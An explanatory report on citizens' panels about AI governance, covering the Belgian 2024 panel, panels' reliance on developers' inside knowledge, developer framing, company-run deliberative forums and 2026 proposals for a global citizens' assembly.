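# Citizens' panels on artificial intelligence and their dependence on industry expertise

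## What citizens' panels on AI are and what only developers know

A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who learn about a public issue, discuss it and make recommendations to the body that convened them. It is also called a citizens' assembly or mini-public, and the lottery is called sortition. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Athenian democracy and dates its revival to the 2010s, with the Irish panels on same-sex marriage and abortion among the best-known cases. Organisers today usually adjust the lottery so that the members match the population in age, sex, education and region. The panel then resembles the country's population, except that its members have spent several days studying the question.

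A proposal published in June in Fortune (2023) called for a global citizens' assembly on the limits of artificial intelligence (AI), with local assemblies to write policies for particular places. It cited as a precedent the Conference on the Future of Europe of 2021–22, which had four panels of 200 citizens each. The panels on AI that followed were smaller and mostly national. They also had more difficulty getting facts than a panel on marriage law, which can rely on public records and on people with no commercial interest in the subject. A handful of companies, the developers, make the most capable AI systems of the day, known as frontier models, and some of the important information about these systems never leaves those companies.

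### From invitation to handover

The Belgian panel of 2024 is a good example of the procedure because its organisers published nearly every step. Belgium's foreign ministry commissioned it during the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments negotiate laws. The steps and numbers below come from the presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024).

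On 9 January 2024 the organisers sent 16,200 invitations to addresses picked at random from a commercial database of three million Belgian residents. Just over 7 per cent of the recipients, 1,170 people, volunteered. On 29 January the organisers drew 60 members from these volunteers in a second lottery. They sorted the volunteers by language, region, age, sex, socioeconomic situation, origin and eligibility to vote in the European elections, so that each group had roughly its due share of seats.

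The organisers held two draws, and people who received an invitation letter after the first chose whether to enter the second. Those who volunteered for three weekends on AI were probably more interested in the subject than those who did not, and sorting by age or region cannot correct for that. Poorer people volunteer less often, so the organisers sent half of the letters to people in a less favourable socioeconomic situation. The panel came close to its targets but did not meet them all. Of its 60 members, 28 (47 per cent) had some form of higher education, against a target of 41 per cent. Twenty-three were aged 16 to 24, a deliberate choice because many of them would be voting in a European election for the first time.

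Politicians, party employees, serving diplomats and anyone connected with the organising bodies could not take part, but the list of exclusions did not mention employees of technology companies. A convener worried about industry influence might want to exclude them too, or at least ask candidates whether they work for one. But a draw of 60 people is unlikely to include many, and excluding any trade makes the panel a little less representative of the population.

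Each member received 320 euros, and the organisers provided childcare, interpreters and, for those who lived far away, a hotel. All 60 turned up at the start, and three dropped out later.

The learning began with online information sessions in February. On the first weekend, members tried out or watched 15 applications of AI, in fields from health to defence, and wrote down questions, which they put to a group of experts the next morning. The speakers over the three weekends came from universities, business and government. Members spent most of the second weekend in discussion. They worked in small groups on themes they had chosen, such as work, education and Europe's place in the world, and considered what would be desirable and undesirable in each. They rotated between groups so that everyone worked on more than one theme.

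Members spent the third weekend, 20 and 21 April, drafting and voting. A further group of experts criticised the draft, and the members revised it that afternoon. This stage deserves close attention from anyone judging a panel, because comments on a nearly finished text can change the wording when little time remains to argue about it. On the last day members voted separately on whether to include each of nine key messages in the report. Every message passed almost unanimously. The organisers printed the reasons of those who objected or abstained, including one man who agreed with the content but felt that he had had too little chance to join the debate.

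The panel handed over its nine messages on 25 May 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), an account on a German website about citizens' assemblies, the recipients were political decision-makers, companies and the King Baudouin Foundation, a Belgian charity. The messages were not binding on any of them. The members seem to have known this, because they wrote in their introduction that they had done their part and now expected decision-makers to do theirs.

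### Three kinds of dependence

A panel member might ask how a chatbot produces its answers, which a competent teacher can explain. Another might ask whether stricter rules on training data would hold back useful research. Many people can answer that, but a good number of them are paid by the companies that the rules would bind. If a member asks what a developer's newest, unreleased model did when the company tested it for dangerous behaviour, only the developer can say. These problems have different causes and remedies, so calling them all "dependence on industry expertise" confuses them.

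Lack of general technical knowledge is the least troubling of these gaps. Nearly everyone chosen by lottery lacks it, whether the subject is AI, nuclear waste or pensions, and a few hours of good teaching give them enough to follow an argument. The Belgian organisers left the inner workings of AI out of the programme because they saw the expertise of such a panel as social and human. That choice is defensible, but it has a drawback. The members themselves complained of how little citizens knew about the development of AI, and when they voted on their economic message, one of them remarked that it was logical for the group to have little to say on a matter it knew less about. A university lecturer can fill this gap without a developer present. A convener who invites a company to explain the basics lets it shape the members' first impressions and gains nothing that would be hard to find elsewhere.

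Panels have more reason for concern when an expert's knowledge and income come from the same place. The education chapter of *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), puts 62.75 per cent of the new AI PhDs of 2024 in the United States and Canada in industry, 31.59 per cent in academia and less than 5 per cent in government. These figures cover only new doctorates in two countries, not all AI researchers. The trend is more favourable to panels, since the number of new PhDs rose by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024 and all of that growth went to academia. The research chapter, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), attributes 68.1 per cent of the AI papers of 2024 to academics and 11.5 per cent to industry. A convener can therefore find a knowledgeable person without an industry salary on most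 subjects, but neither chapter's figures cover less visible ties such as research grants, consultancy and shares.

Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6 per cent, while universities produced one on their own and five together with companies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone released 42 of the 95. Industry's share of frontier models is probably higher still, because Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the list, also counts models as notable for their historical significance or their citations. Very few people therefore gain first-hand experience of building and testing the most advanced systems outside a company, however many papers universities publish.

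The concentration of computing power depends on whether one counts the companies that own the hardware or the developers that use it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of these companies are more suppliers of computing power than AI developers, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. The middle estimates add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual yardstick. This is a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million, with wide margins of error, and is consistent with Epoch AI's separate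 judgement that the leading developers together probably use less than half. It would therefore be accurate to tell a panel that a small group of very large companies, including some frontier developers, controls most of the world's AI hardware, but not that the frontier developers together do.

The remaining facts are known only inside companies: what unreleased models can do, how they behaved in internal tests, which incidents occurred, and what the company plans to build next. This is an information asymmetry in the strict sense, in which one party knows things that the others need and cannot check. A professor of computer science is in much the same position as a panel member with no technical training. Developers have also become less open about models already on sale. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, the amount of training data or the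 training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems, and that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code. Fudan University, in a commentary on the same survey, adds that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

Outsiders can estimate the computing power used to train a model from its hardware and performance, even when the developer gives no number. Epoch AI does this routinely. But such estimates can't reveal whether a model misbehaved in a recent test. The Belgian members noticed the problem and proposed that the European Union should be able to verify the datasets used to train AI models. More recently, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which may narrow the gap between what developers and outsiders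 know. For now, a panel that needs a fact of this kind has to take the developer's word for it, do without it, or say in its report that nobody outside the company could confirm it.

### Developer framing

A witness can influence a panel without saying anything false if the members accept the assumptions behind the testimony. Developer framing means presenting AI in a way that takes the developers' assumptions as given. Three of these assumptions are common enough that a convener can listen for them, and the Belgian report shows signs of all three.

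One assumption is that the development of AI is inevitable. If so, people can only discuss how to adapt, and the options of slowing down or not building certain systems are excluded without debate. The Belgian members opened their report with a poem by one of them, which contains the line "The genie is out of the bottle, a world without AI is gone". In their message on work, they give everyone a duty to adapt, naming individuals, employers and trade unions but not developers.

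Another argument treats policy as a race between countries, in which every domestic rule helps a rival. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls "If we slow down, China wins" the main argument that American developers and officials use against binding regulation. Members of the Belgian panel expressed a milder version. They wanted global agreements on AI and doubted that Europe could win a global competition, but they warned that such agreements might slow European development and benefit other powers.

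The third assumption is that AI causes harm because people use it carelessly, so the remedy is education. The Belgian panel devoted a whole message to learning to handle AI, with school lessons, information campaigns and responsible use from an early age. These measures are sensible, but they place no obligation on the company that designed the product. One member raised the question of responsibility when the panel discussed making polluters pay for AI's environmental impact, asking whether the polluter was the user or the developer.

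These ideas need not have come from developers. They circulate widely, and at least one was in the Belgian government's programme for the presidency before the panel met, which presented AI as a means to European competitiveness. The members also departed from the industry's line in places. The poem that mentions the genie also compares AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom, and the message on economic power warns that monopolies could endanger democracy, with OpenAI as the example. Not all developers hold the assumptions attributed to them. Landemore and Tang recount that in September 2026 the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, argued that progress in AI models should slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours.

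The assumptions behind a frame may be true. Perhaps nobody can stop the development of AI, and perhaps careless users do cause most of the harm. The problem with a frame is that it treats such claims as settled without debate. Judging whether developer framing shaped a panel therefore requires knowing whether the members heard a well-informed person deny the assumption and had time to discuss the denial. The wording of the final report is not enough to establish this.

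### Capture and honest reliance

The term "regulatory capture" fits a citizens' panel badly, even one that has heard mostly from developers. It describes a regulator that has come to serve the companies it regulates, for instance because its officials hope to work for them later. Panel members don't regulate companies, and they meet for only a few weekends for a modest fee, so their careers don't depend on pleasing a company. If capture occurs at all, it is more likely to affect the convener, who chooses the question and the speakers and will still deal with the industry after the panel ends.

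A panel can also rely on industry honestly, as when a convener with no wish to please anybody invites a developer because nobody else knows the answer. From the outside, this can look identical to capture, since in both cases a company employee explains the company's product to the members. The result may also be the same, because sixty honest people who hear only one side can write the same report as a captured panel.

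Capture can be distinguished from honest reliance by whether the convener could have used other experts. Many academics could have explained how language models work or what the EU's AI Act requires, so a line-up of company staff on those subjects calls for an explanation. If the subject was an unreleased model, only the company had the information, and there is little basis for a charge of capture. Capture calls for a different convener or rules on conflicts of interest. A new convener would not fix honest reliance, because they would have to ask the same company. Disclosure would help, as would access for someone the company does not control.

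The boundary between them is not fixed. A convener that needs a developer's goodwill to get facts has a reason not to offend it, and over several panels avoiding offence can become a habit. Landemore and Tang see a related weakness in the evaluators whom developers have promised to admit. They argue that as long as the developers engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they judge against, the findings will not reassure a rival company or government. A panel that relied on those findings would be relying indirectly on the developers.

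### The main panels since 2023

Most of the panels on AI have been national, and all have been temporary. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a recommendation that the British government set up a permanent one.

The earliest panel in the table below is American. Its organisers, writing in Tech Policy Press, call it the first national public assembly on AI governance in the United States and say that its members came from 21 states; Brookings gives its date and conveners. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for a public say over data and AI, organised the British panel the following month. *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024) found that many of the Belgian panel's messages resembled the British panel's conclusions. The Swiss assembly, described in EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, got 7,000 randomly selected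 addresses from the Federal Statistical Office, whereas Belgium had used a commercial source.

The last entry is a borderline case, since the European panel that ended in November 2026 was about democratic resilience. Technology was only one of its themes, according to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026). *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a forum on AI agents that the table leaves out because it was a joint exercise with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and so belongs to a different type.

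| Panel | Date | Size | Convener | Place | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI | October 2023 | 40 | Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, with the Center for New Democratic Processes | United States, by video | Risk assessment, accountability and the harms of particular uses of AI |
| People's Panel on AI | November 2023 | – | Connected by Data | United Kingdom | AI in general |
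| Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI | February–April 2024 | 60 | Belgian foreign ministry, for the EU Council presidency | Brussels | The development of AI in the European Union |
| Citizens' Assembly on AI | November 2025 | – | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva and Demoscan | French-speaking Switzerland | The role AI should play in society |
| European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience | Ended 21 November 2026 | About 150 | European Commission | European Union | Democratic resilience, with technology as one theme |

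## Choosing who convenes and pays for the panel

The convener of a panel on AI usually sets the question, controls the budget, approves the witnesses and decides how to respond to the report. Members may influence these decisions a little once they have met, but they can't undo them. A convener can, however, give up some of these powers. A panel paid for by a company could be more independent of the industry than one paid for by a ministry, if the company let others choose the question and the witnesses and committed to responding properly to the report. So far, developers have let others run their panels and publish the results, but have mostly kept control of the question and the response.

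### What each convener controls and wants

A government is the only convener that can turn a recommendation into law. It pays for the panel from taxes, so no company can withdraw the money if the panel goes against the company's interests. In return, the government hopes for public support. If it has already settled its policy, the panel is citizenwashing, which means using public participation to make a finished decision look popular.

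Governments also have interests in the AI industry. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, recounts that President Trump threatened the frontier developers with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. In late September 2026 their executives signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to regulate themselves. An official of the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating several of the signatories, explained the agency's position by saying, "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely." Austin also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. If that administration convened a panel on the pace of development, the members would have good reason to distrust the choice of question and speakers, even if no company had influenced either.

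Advocates of state-convened panels usually cite Ireland's assemblies on marriage and abortion, and an Irish parliamentary committee has called for the state to convene one on AI. The committee can only recommend this, and the government would still have to set the question, budget and date.

A university can convene a panel without having to please voters or customers. Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University could convene the American assembly of 2023 without asking a ministry or a company what findings it wanted, and the Swiss assembly also had a university host. But a university cannot require anyone to respond to the report. Its researchers have a reason to keep the next sponsor interested, because panels bring them data, publications and a reputation for their method. Universities also run panels for paying clients, so a university's name on a report does not show who convened the panel.

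Charities are in a similar position to universities but are more committed to a cause. Connected by Data, the campaign group behind the British panel, gains if panels look useful, but has little reason to flatter developers. It also depends on grants, including one from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, which paid for its design work on a global assembly. Like a university, a charity has to persuade somebody else to act on the results.

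A developer can act on a panel's recommendation faster than any other possible convener, because it can change its own product without passing a law. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the organisers of a forum for several companies promised them a better fit between product and market, trust and legitimacy with users, and closer relations between companies that would help them develop industry standards. A company can pursue these ordinary business aims honestly, but they give it no reason to ask the public whether it should build the product at all.

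### What the developers' own exercises asked and changed

AI developers have run larger exercises than any government has. Most of these exercises differ from a citizens' panel because participants rate proposals instead of writing recommendations.

| Exercise | Date | Participants | Countries | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Community Forum on the metaverse | December 2022 | 6,488 | 32 countries | Bullying and harassment in closed virtual spaces |
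| Meta Community Forum on generative AI | October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | How chatbots should deal with users |
| Meta's second forum on generative AI | October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | How AI agents should deal with users |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI | 2023 | Ten teams, each with its own design | – | Ways of gathering public input |
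| Anthropic's public constitution | 2023 | About 1,000 | United States | Principles for a language model |
| Industry-Wide Forum | November 2025 | 503 | India, United States | How people want to use AI agents |

The forum of 2023 is the best documented. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes its method, Deliberative Polling, a trademarked procedure that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab directs. Participants fill in a survey, discuss the subject in small groups, put questions to experts and then fill in the survey again. A control group completes both surveys without the discussion, so that researchers can separate the effect of deliberation from a general change in opinion. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its panels, which people join by signing up. Of these, 5,476 were interested, and YouGov invited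 3,974 of them, of whom 1,545 took part. The sample is large and carefully weighted, but it wasn't drawn by sortition like the Belgian panel, whose organisers wrote to addresses picked at random.

Meta chose the four countries and helped design the forum with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts. The Behavioural Insights Team gives itself a bigger role than Stanford's account does, writing that it "designed and delivered" the forum, "sponsored by Meta". Whoever wrote the briefing, an outside committee checked it for the sponsor, which guards against false or one-sided statements but less well against a narrow agenda.

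The agenda consisted of 38 proposals, which Stanford reports under twelve headings. They include whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, whether it may remember past conversations, how human it should seem and whether people may use it for romance. All twelve concern what a chatbot does in a conversation, and none covers whether outsiders should test it before release, who should pay when it does harm or whether the company should have to obey rules it did not write. Participants only rated proposals, so they could not add these questions to the results, whereas a group that drafts its own text can add a paragraph that the convener did not want.

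Participants became somewhat more favourable to AI. The share who thought that it had a positive impact rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in the United States and from 65.8 to 74.6 per cent in Spain. Other results make it harder to attribute this shift to the sponsor's influence. Agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in both countries. Compared with the control group, the biggest change in both Brazil and the United States was a fall in support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, a result that a company reliant on personal data is unlikely to have wanted.

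Most opinions moved little. Chang and colleagues found statistically significant differences from the control group on eleven proposals in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. They tested about three dozen proposals per country, so at the usual 5 per cent threshold one would expect about two differences in each country by chance. The Spanish figure is far above that, but the American one is weak evidence of an effect.

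Meta promised less than its publicity might suggest. It says that Stanford publishes the final results, that Meta's teams use them to inform product and policy decisions, and that it posts updates on what it has implemented. A Meta manager told Democracy Technologies, a website on digital participation, that "the commitment is very real". When the results appeared, Broxmeyer (2024) wrote for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that its teams had been reviewing them because they could help to plan future work. Broxmeyer announced another forum but named no product changes.

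The metaverse forum of 2022 has a better record on this point. Meta says it played "a direct role" in the addition of mute assist, which detects speech automatically, to the tools it offers people who build worlds on its Horizon platform. This is the clearest case of a product change that Meta attributes to a forum. The connection is a little odd, though, because Meta had confined the discussion to closed virtual spaces but describes mute assist as a tool for public ones. Outsiders cannot verify how much the forum contributed to the decision.

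Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) lists two questions for the 2024 forum: how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", and how agents and users should interact. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. The first question is how, not whether, agents should provide such experiences, so a participant who prefers an agent that waits for instructions and remembers nothing has to dispute the question's premise.

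OpenAI instead paid other people to experiment. Its programme offered grants of $100,000 for ways of letting the public decide how AI systems should behave, though the company said from the start that the results would not bind it for the time being. Nearly 1,000 teams applied and ten received money. The teams had no common sample or briefing, so each has to be judged separately. One of them, Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), opened its report by asking who should make decisions about this technology and under what oversight, which is a broader question than any Meta asked. Company funding therefore does not always lead to a narrow agenda, but in this case it didn't lead to much action either. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University who advised the programme, says that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could have supported. OpenAI was also linked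 to a separate exercise in which members of the public ranked the risks of AI.

Anthropic's exercise had the most direct effect on a model. The company trains its models to follow a list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, to collect such principles from about 1,000 Americans, who proposed and voted on statements online. The participants did not hear witnesses, so this was closer to a consultation than to a panel. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in some areas this model's answers were less biased than those of the version trained on the company's own list. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But Landemore notes that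 a small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026, with input from the model itself and a handful of outside experts.

The Industry-Wide Forum of 2025 brought together Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Sharing the cost and the agenda among six companies should make it harder for any one of them to steer the result. It does not protect against interests that all six share, and several of them plan to sell or use AI agents. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants were comfortable with agents for routine tasks and wary of them in medicine and finance, though less wary if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's account, updated four months after the event, does not mention any resulting change.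 The companies had promised to make the findings public, and Stanford has done so.

According to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, academics and non-profit groups vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of them also answered participants' questions as experts. The vetters included the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Indian academic institutions and the Collective Intelligence Project. The Collective Intelligence Project was also advising the companies on the forum, and it counts itself among the conveners in its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*. Its comments on the briefing may have been excellent, but a convener who wants independent vetting should choose people with no other part in the event.

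The companies generally let somebody else run the discussion, check the briefing and publish the results, but they kept the choice of subject and the decision about what to do afterwards. Austin makes a similar complaint about the safety standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building. They have modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but that one works because a government agency oversees it. Nobody oversees a Community Forum. A university or charity asked to run one could agree only if the contract lets participants add their own questions and requires the company to answer each result in writing by a fixed date, with reasons where it declines to act.

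### Company money in the study of deliberation

Some political scientists' objections go beyond individual forums. They point out that AI companies fund research on AI and democracy, and that the companies favour deliberation among randomly chosen people. In their view, this form of democracy appeals to engineers because it looks like a procedure for combining many individual opinions into one good answer. Parties, trade unions and social movements look messier, but they last from year to year and can bargain with a company, while a panel of sixty strangers disbands after three weekends and cannot call a strike or put up a candidate.

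The ties to AI companies are easy to find. OpenAI paid for ten experiments, Meta for three forums, and Anthropic for a model trained on public principles. A transcript published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs records Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, asking Audrey Tang, then the minister, how far a broader group of people could decide questions of AI policy. Tang is now a senior research fellow at the Collective Intelligence Project, and Landemore advised OpenAI. Both disclose these connections, and neither's writing seems to favor the industry. Still, a convener will find that many of the best-known experts on deliberation and AI have worked with a developer. It is harder to say what share of the field's money comes from the companies.

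Landemore responds to doubts about such exercises by arguing that they work. She sees the Anthropic experiment as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. That is a good answer to people who think the public has nothing to contribute to the design of AI, but it does not address the objection about money, which concerns the kinds of participation that nobody pays to study. A company can welcome a less biased chatbot and still prefer not to fund research on how its users might organise against it. The critics accept that citizens' juries can play a useful subsidiary role. Their objection gives anyone running a panel a reason to invite unions, patients' groups and other organised interests as witnesses, and to ask any adviser on method who has paid for their work.

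### Two proposals of 2026

In August 2026 Landemore proposed using the companies' own platforms to consult people around the world. In September Landemore and Tang proposed a global assembly independent of the companies and of national governments. The two plans partly fit together.

The August plan assumes that time is short. Given several years, Landemore would prefer in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. But AI may change the world sooner than that, and only a few companies can reach enough people quickly. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Meta reports a similar number for its assistant, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million.

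Landemore proposes a three-tier process for writing a global constitution for AI. In the first tier, people would answer questions from the companies' models about what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models would turn the answers into a draft within months, showing where regions disagree instead of averaging their views. In the second, people would discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems as moderators. The third would consist of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a concluding global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace all the earlier work. The constitution would have roughly the force of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments find embarrassing to ignore.

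Landemore concedes several weaknesses. The users of these platforms are not a representative sample of humanity. The models that would summarise their answers have values of their own, and the essay cites an Economist investigation that found 25 leading models often gave more extreme answers than the average respondent in any of 88 countries. The public also could not see how a model had turned millions of answers into one text. A debate between several models would leave a better record than a single model would, but a few companies would still control them all. Landemore responds that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. But that correction took well over a century in some countries, and the fast tier is proposed because there may be very little time.

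The September plan is about trust between rivals. Landemore and Tang compare the race to build frontier models to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory that goes back to Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare stands for the temporary lead that a company or country gains by racing on.

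Suppose a share of the stag is worth S, a hare is worth H, and p is the probability that all the other hunters stay. A hunter who stays can expect pS, and one who leaves is sure of H, so staying is better when p is greater than H/S. If a share of the stag is worth four times as much as a hare, a hunter should stay as long as the probability that all the others stay is more than 25 per cent. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, leaving is better even when everyone else is certain to stay. A stag hunt does not need a world government to force anybody to stay. Raising p is enough, which is what Landemore and Tang mean by assurance.

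The threshold is probably higher between states than the parable suggests. A hunter who is let down goes hungry, but a country that holds back while its rival races on may end up at the rival's mercy. If that loss is L, staying is better only when p is greater than (H + L)/(S + L). With S at 4, H at 1 and L at 4, the threshold rises from 25 to 62.5 per cent. If a government values the lead more than the shared slowdown, the game is no longer a stag hunt and assurance will not help. The American official who wanted to win the race absolutely may well have that preference.

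Under the September plan, assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators with access to the companies' systems could provide the verification, if rivals trusted them. The assembly would be the witness. Its members would represent humanity's diversity and owe nothing to any company or government. They could reasonably decide how much risk is acceptable and how fast is too fast, because these are judgements about values. But they would depend on the evaluators to find out whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace, so the Chinese or US government would trust the assembly's word only as far as it trusted the evaluators.

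The two plans fit together as a sequence, because the August plan ends in a global assembly that may overrule the earlier tiers, and the September assembly could be that body. But they conflict over who can be trusted to take part. If a rival state cannot trust evaluators engaged by a developer, it has even less reason to trust a summary of world opinion written by the developer's own model. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's assistant are also largely unavailable in mainland China. A first tier built on them would leave out most of the population of one of the two countries whose trust matters most, unless Chinese companies ran a parallel consultation. Landemore also appeals to technology leaders in China, but somebody would then have to reconcile two consultations run by rival companies.

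The plans could be combined if the first tier supplied the assembly only with raw material. The companies would publish the answers with personal details removed, and researchers chosen by the assembly would summarise them. The members would be free to ignore all of this material. This would take longer than Landemore's few months, but it would keep the companies' models from drafting the text that everyone else has to comment on.

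### Who would pay for a global assembly

Funding is another difficulty. In August, Landemore wrote that citizens' assemblies need official standing, public funding and a commitment to act, and that only public authorities can provide these. In September, Landemore and Tang wanted an assembly independent of both national governments and the companies. Taken strictly, that would rule out funding from either.

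The United Nations, which Landemore calls the natural convener of the concluding assembly, would be a compromise. Nearly all governments fund it, so a pooled contribution would keep any one of them from controlling the assembly's budget, but a large contributor that disliked the question could still stop paying. Private foundations could act faster, but several of the biggest owe their wealth to the technology industry, and a rival government might not distinguish between an American foundation and an American company. Assemblies need money before anyone knows what they will conclude, so whoever pays should pay the full sum in advance.

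A global panel could build on an existing effort. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a permanent global citizens' assembly was already being set up, with climate as its first subject. That assembly is now one of about thirty listed supporters of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make public deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. The other supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body) and several universities, but no frontier developers. Connected by Data is the campaign's interim secretariat.

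The campaign launched a white paper around meetings in Geneva in July 2026, then sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* warns in its summary that governance without public participation will lack legitimacy and may provoke a backlash. In September the organisers held workshops, online and in the United States, to design a toolkit for local assemblies. This work is useful preparation, but much more is needed to create an assembly whose conclusions could reassure a rival government.

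Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists several cheaper designs. In one, partners around the world hold local dialogues to a common plan, and somebody combines the findings in a global report. Another is a commissioning body, a group of experts with a budget to buy deliberation on AI from existing assemblies. For example, it might pay a standing climate assembly to consider the environmental impact of AI and supply the experts. Such a body could also make company money less risky to use, if developers, foundations and governments all paid into it and none of them sat on the group that chose the questions and witnesses. The experts on that group would then have a great deal of influence, and a convener would need to examine their funding as carefully as the companies' funding.

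## Deciding what the panel is asked

A convener can make a panel much less dependent on developers by choosing the question well, because some questions about AI can be answered with almost no inside knowledge, while others depend almost entirely on it. The wording also affects whether members can reject a proposal or only suggest how to carry it out.

### Which tasks suit lay members

A panel is best suited to stating values, meaning what a society wants from AI and how much risk it will accept to get it. Technical training does not make anyone better at judging whether faster decisions on welfare claims are worth a few more wrong ones. A panel's slow pace is an advantage for this task. France's citizens' convention on climate did this kind of work. The government had already set a target for cutting emissions, and 150 people chosen by lottery proposed measures to reach it and argued about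 who could fairly bear the cost.

Panel members need little information from developers to say what they value. They need more to judge whether a risk is acceptable, since most people want to know how large a risk is before they accept it. But a panel can set a limit on risk without knowing the present level. Members might decide the highest acceptable chance that a released model would help an amateur make a weapon, and leave evaluators to find out whether a particular model exceeds it. The limit would still stand if the developer's figures later turned out to be wrong, though the verdict on that model would change.

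Diagnosing a technical incident is the task least suited to a panel. Suppose a company's AI agent has wiped a hospital's records. Someone who knows the system has to read the logs within hours, and the company holds them. The details might also help an attacker repeat the damage, so showing them to sixty strangers is risky. Panel members could follow the explanation, but they would hear it after the engineers had finished, and mostly from the company at fault.

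Choosing an emergency response has the same problem of speed. It also raises a question of legitimacy, because officials may want to take drastic action, such as switching off a service that millions of people use. A panel can't make that choice on the day, but it can set limits in advance by saying who may order a shutdown, how long it may last before parliament has to confirm it, and what officials must publish afterwards. Members would need realistic scenarios, which independent researchers can write. Only the officials who later act within the limits would need live information from the developer.

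Reviewing whether institutions acted properly also seems to suit lay people, who do something similar on juries, but it depends on evidence that developers hold. Members compare what a regulator or company did with the standards society expects of it, and there is no hurry. To judge whether a company warned the authorities in time, they have to know when the company found out, and the evidence for that is in its internal messages. A panel, unlike a court, cannot order a company to hand these over. A convener who wants a review should therefore wait until an inquiry with legal powers has collected the evidence.

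### The European panel on virtual worlds

The European Commission asked the European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds (2023) what would be desirable and fair, which is the kind of question best suited to a citizens' panel. Virtual worlds, often called the metaverse, are immersive digital environments in which people meet as animated figures. Drawing on notes they took at all three sessions, Petit and Oleart (2026) argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the Commission had largely settled the answer by how it framed the question.

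Between 2021 and 2023, the Commission ran workshops on virtual and augmented reality, mainly with companies and academics. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that later helped to run the panel, had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before it chose the topic. In the information kit for members, the European Commission (2023) wrote that the EU and its member states were "committed to harness the potential" of virtual worlds while understanding the risks and protecting citizens' rights. It then asked for the "vision, principles, and actions" that should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". Yet it admitted in the same kit that virtual worlds would take many years to develop and that nobody had a clear picture of what they should become. The Commission did not ask the panel whether Europe should promote virtual worlds, although this was still an open question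 in early 2023.

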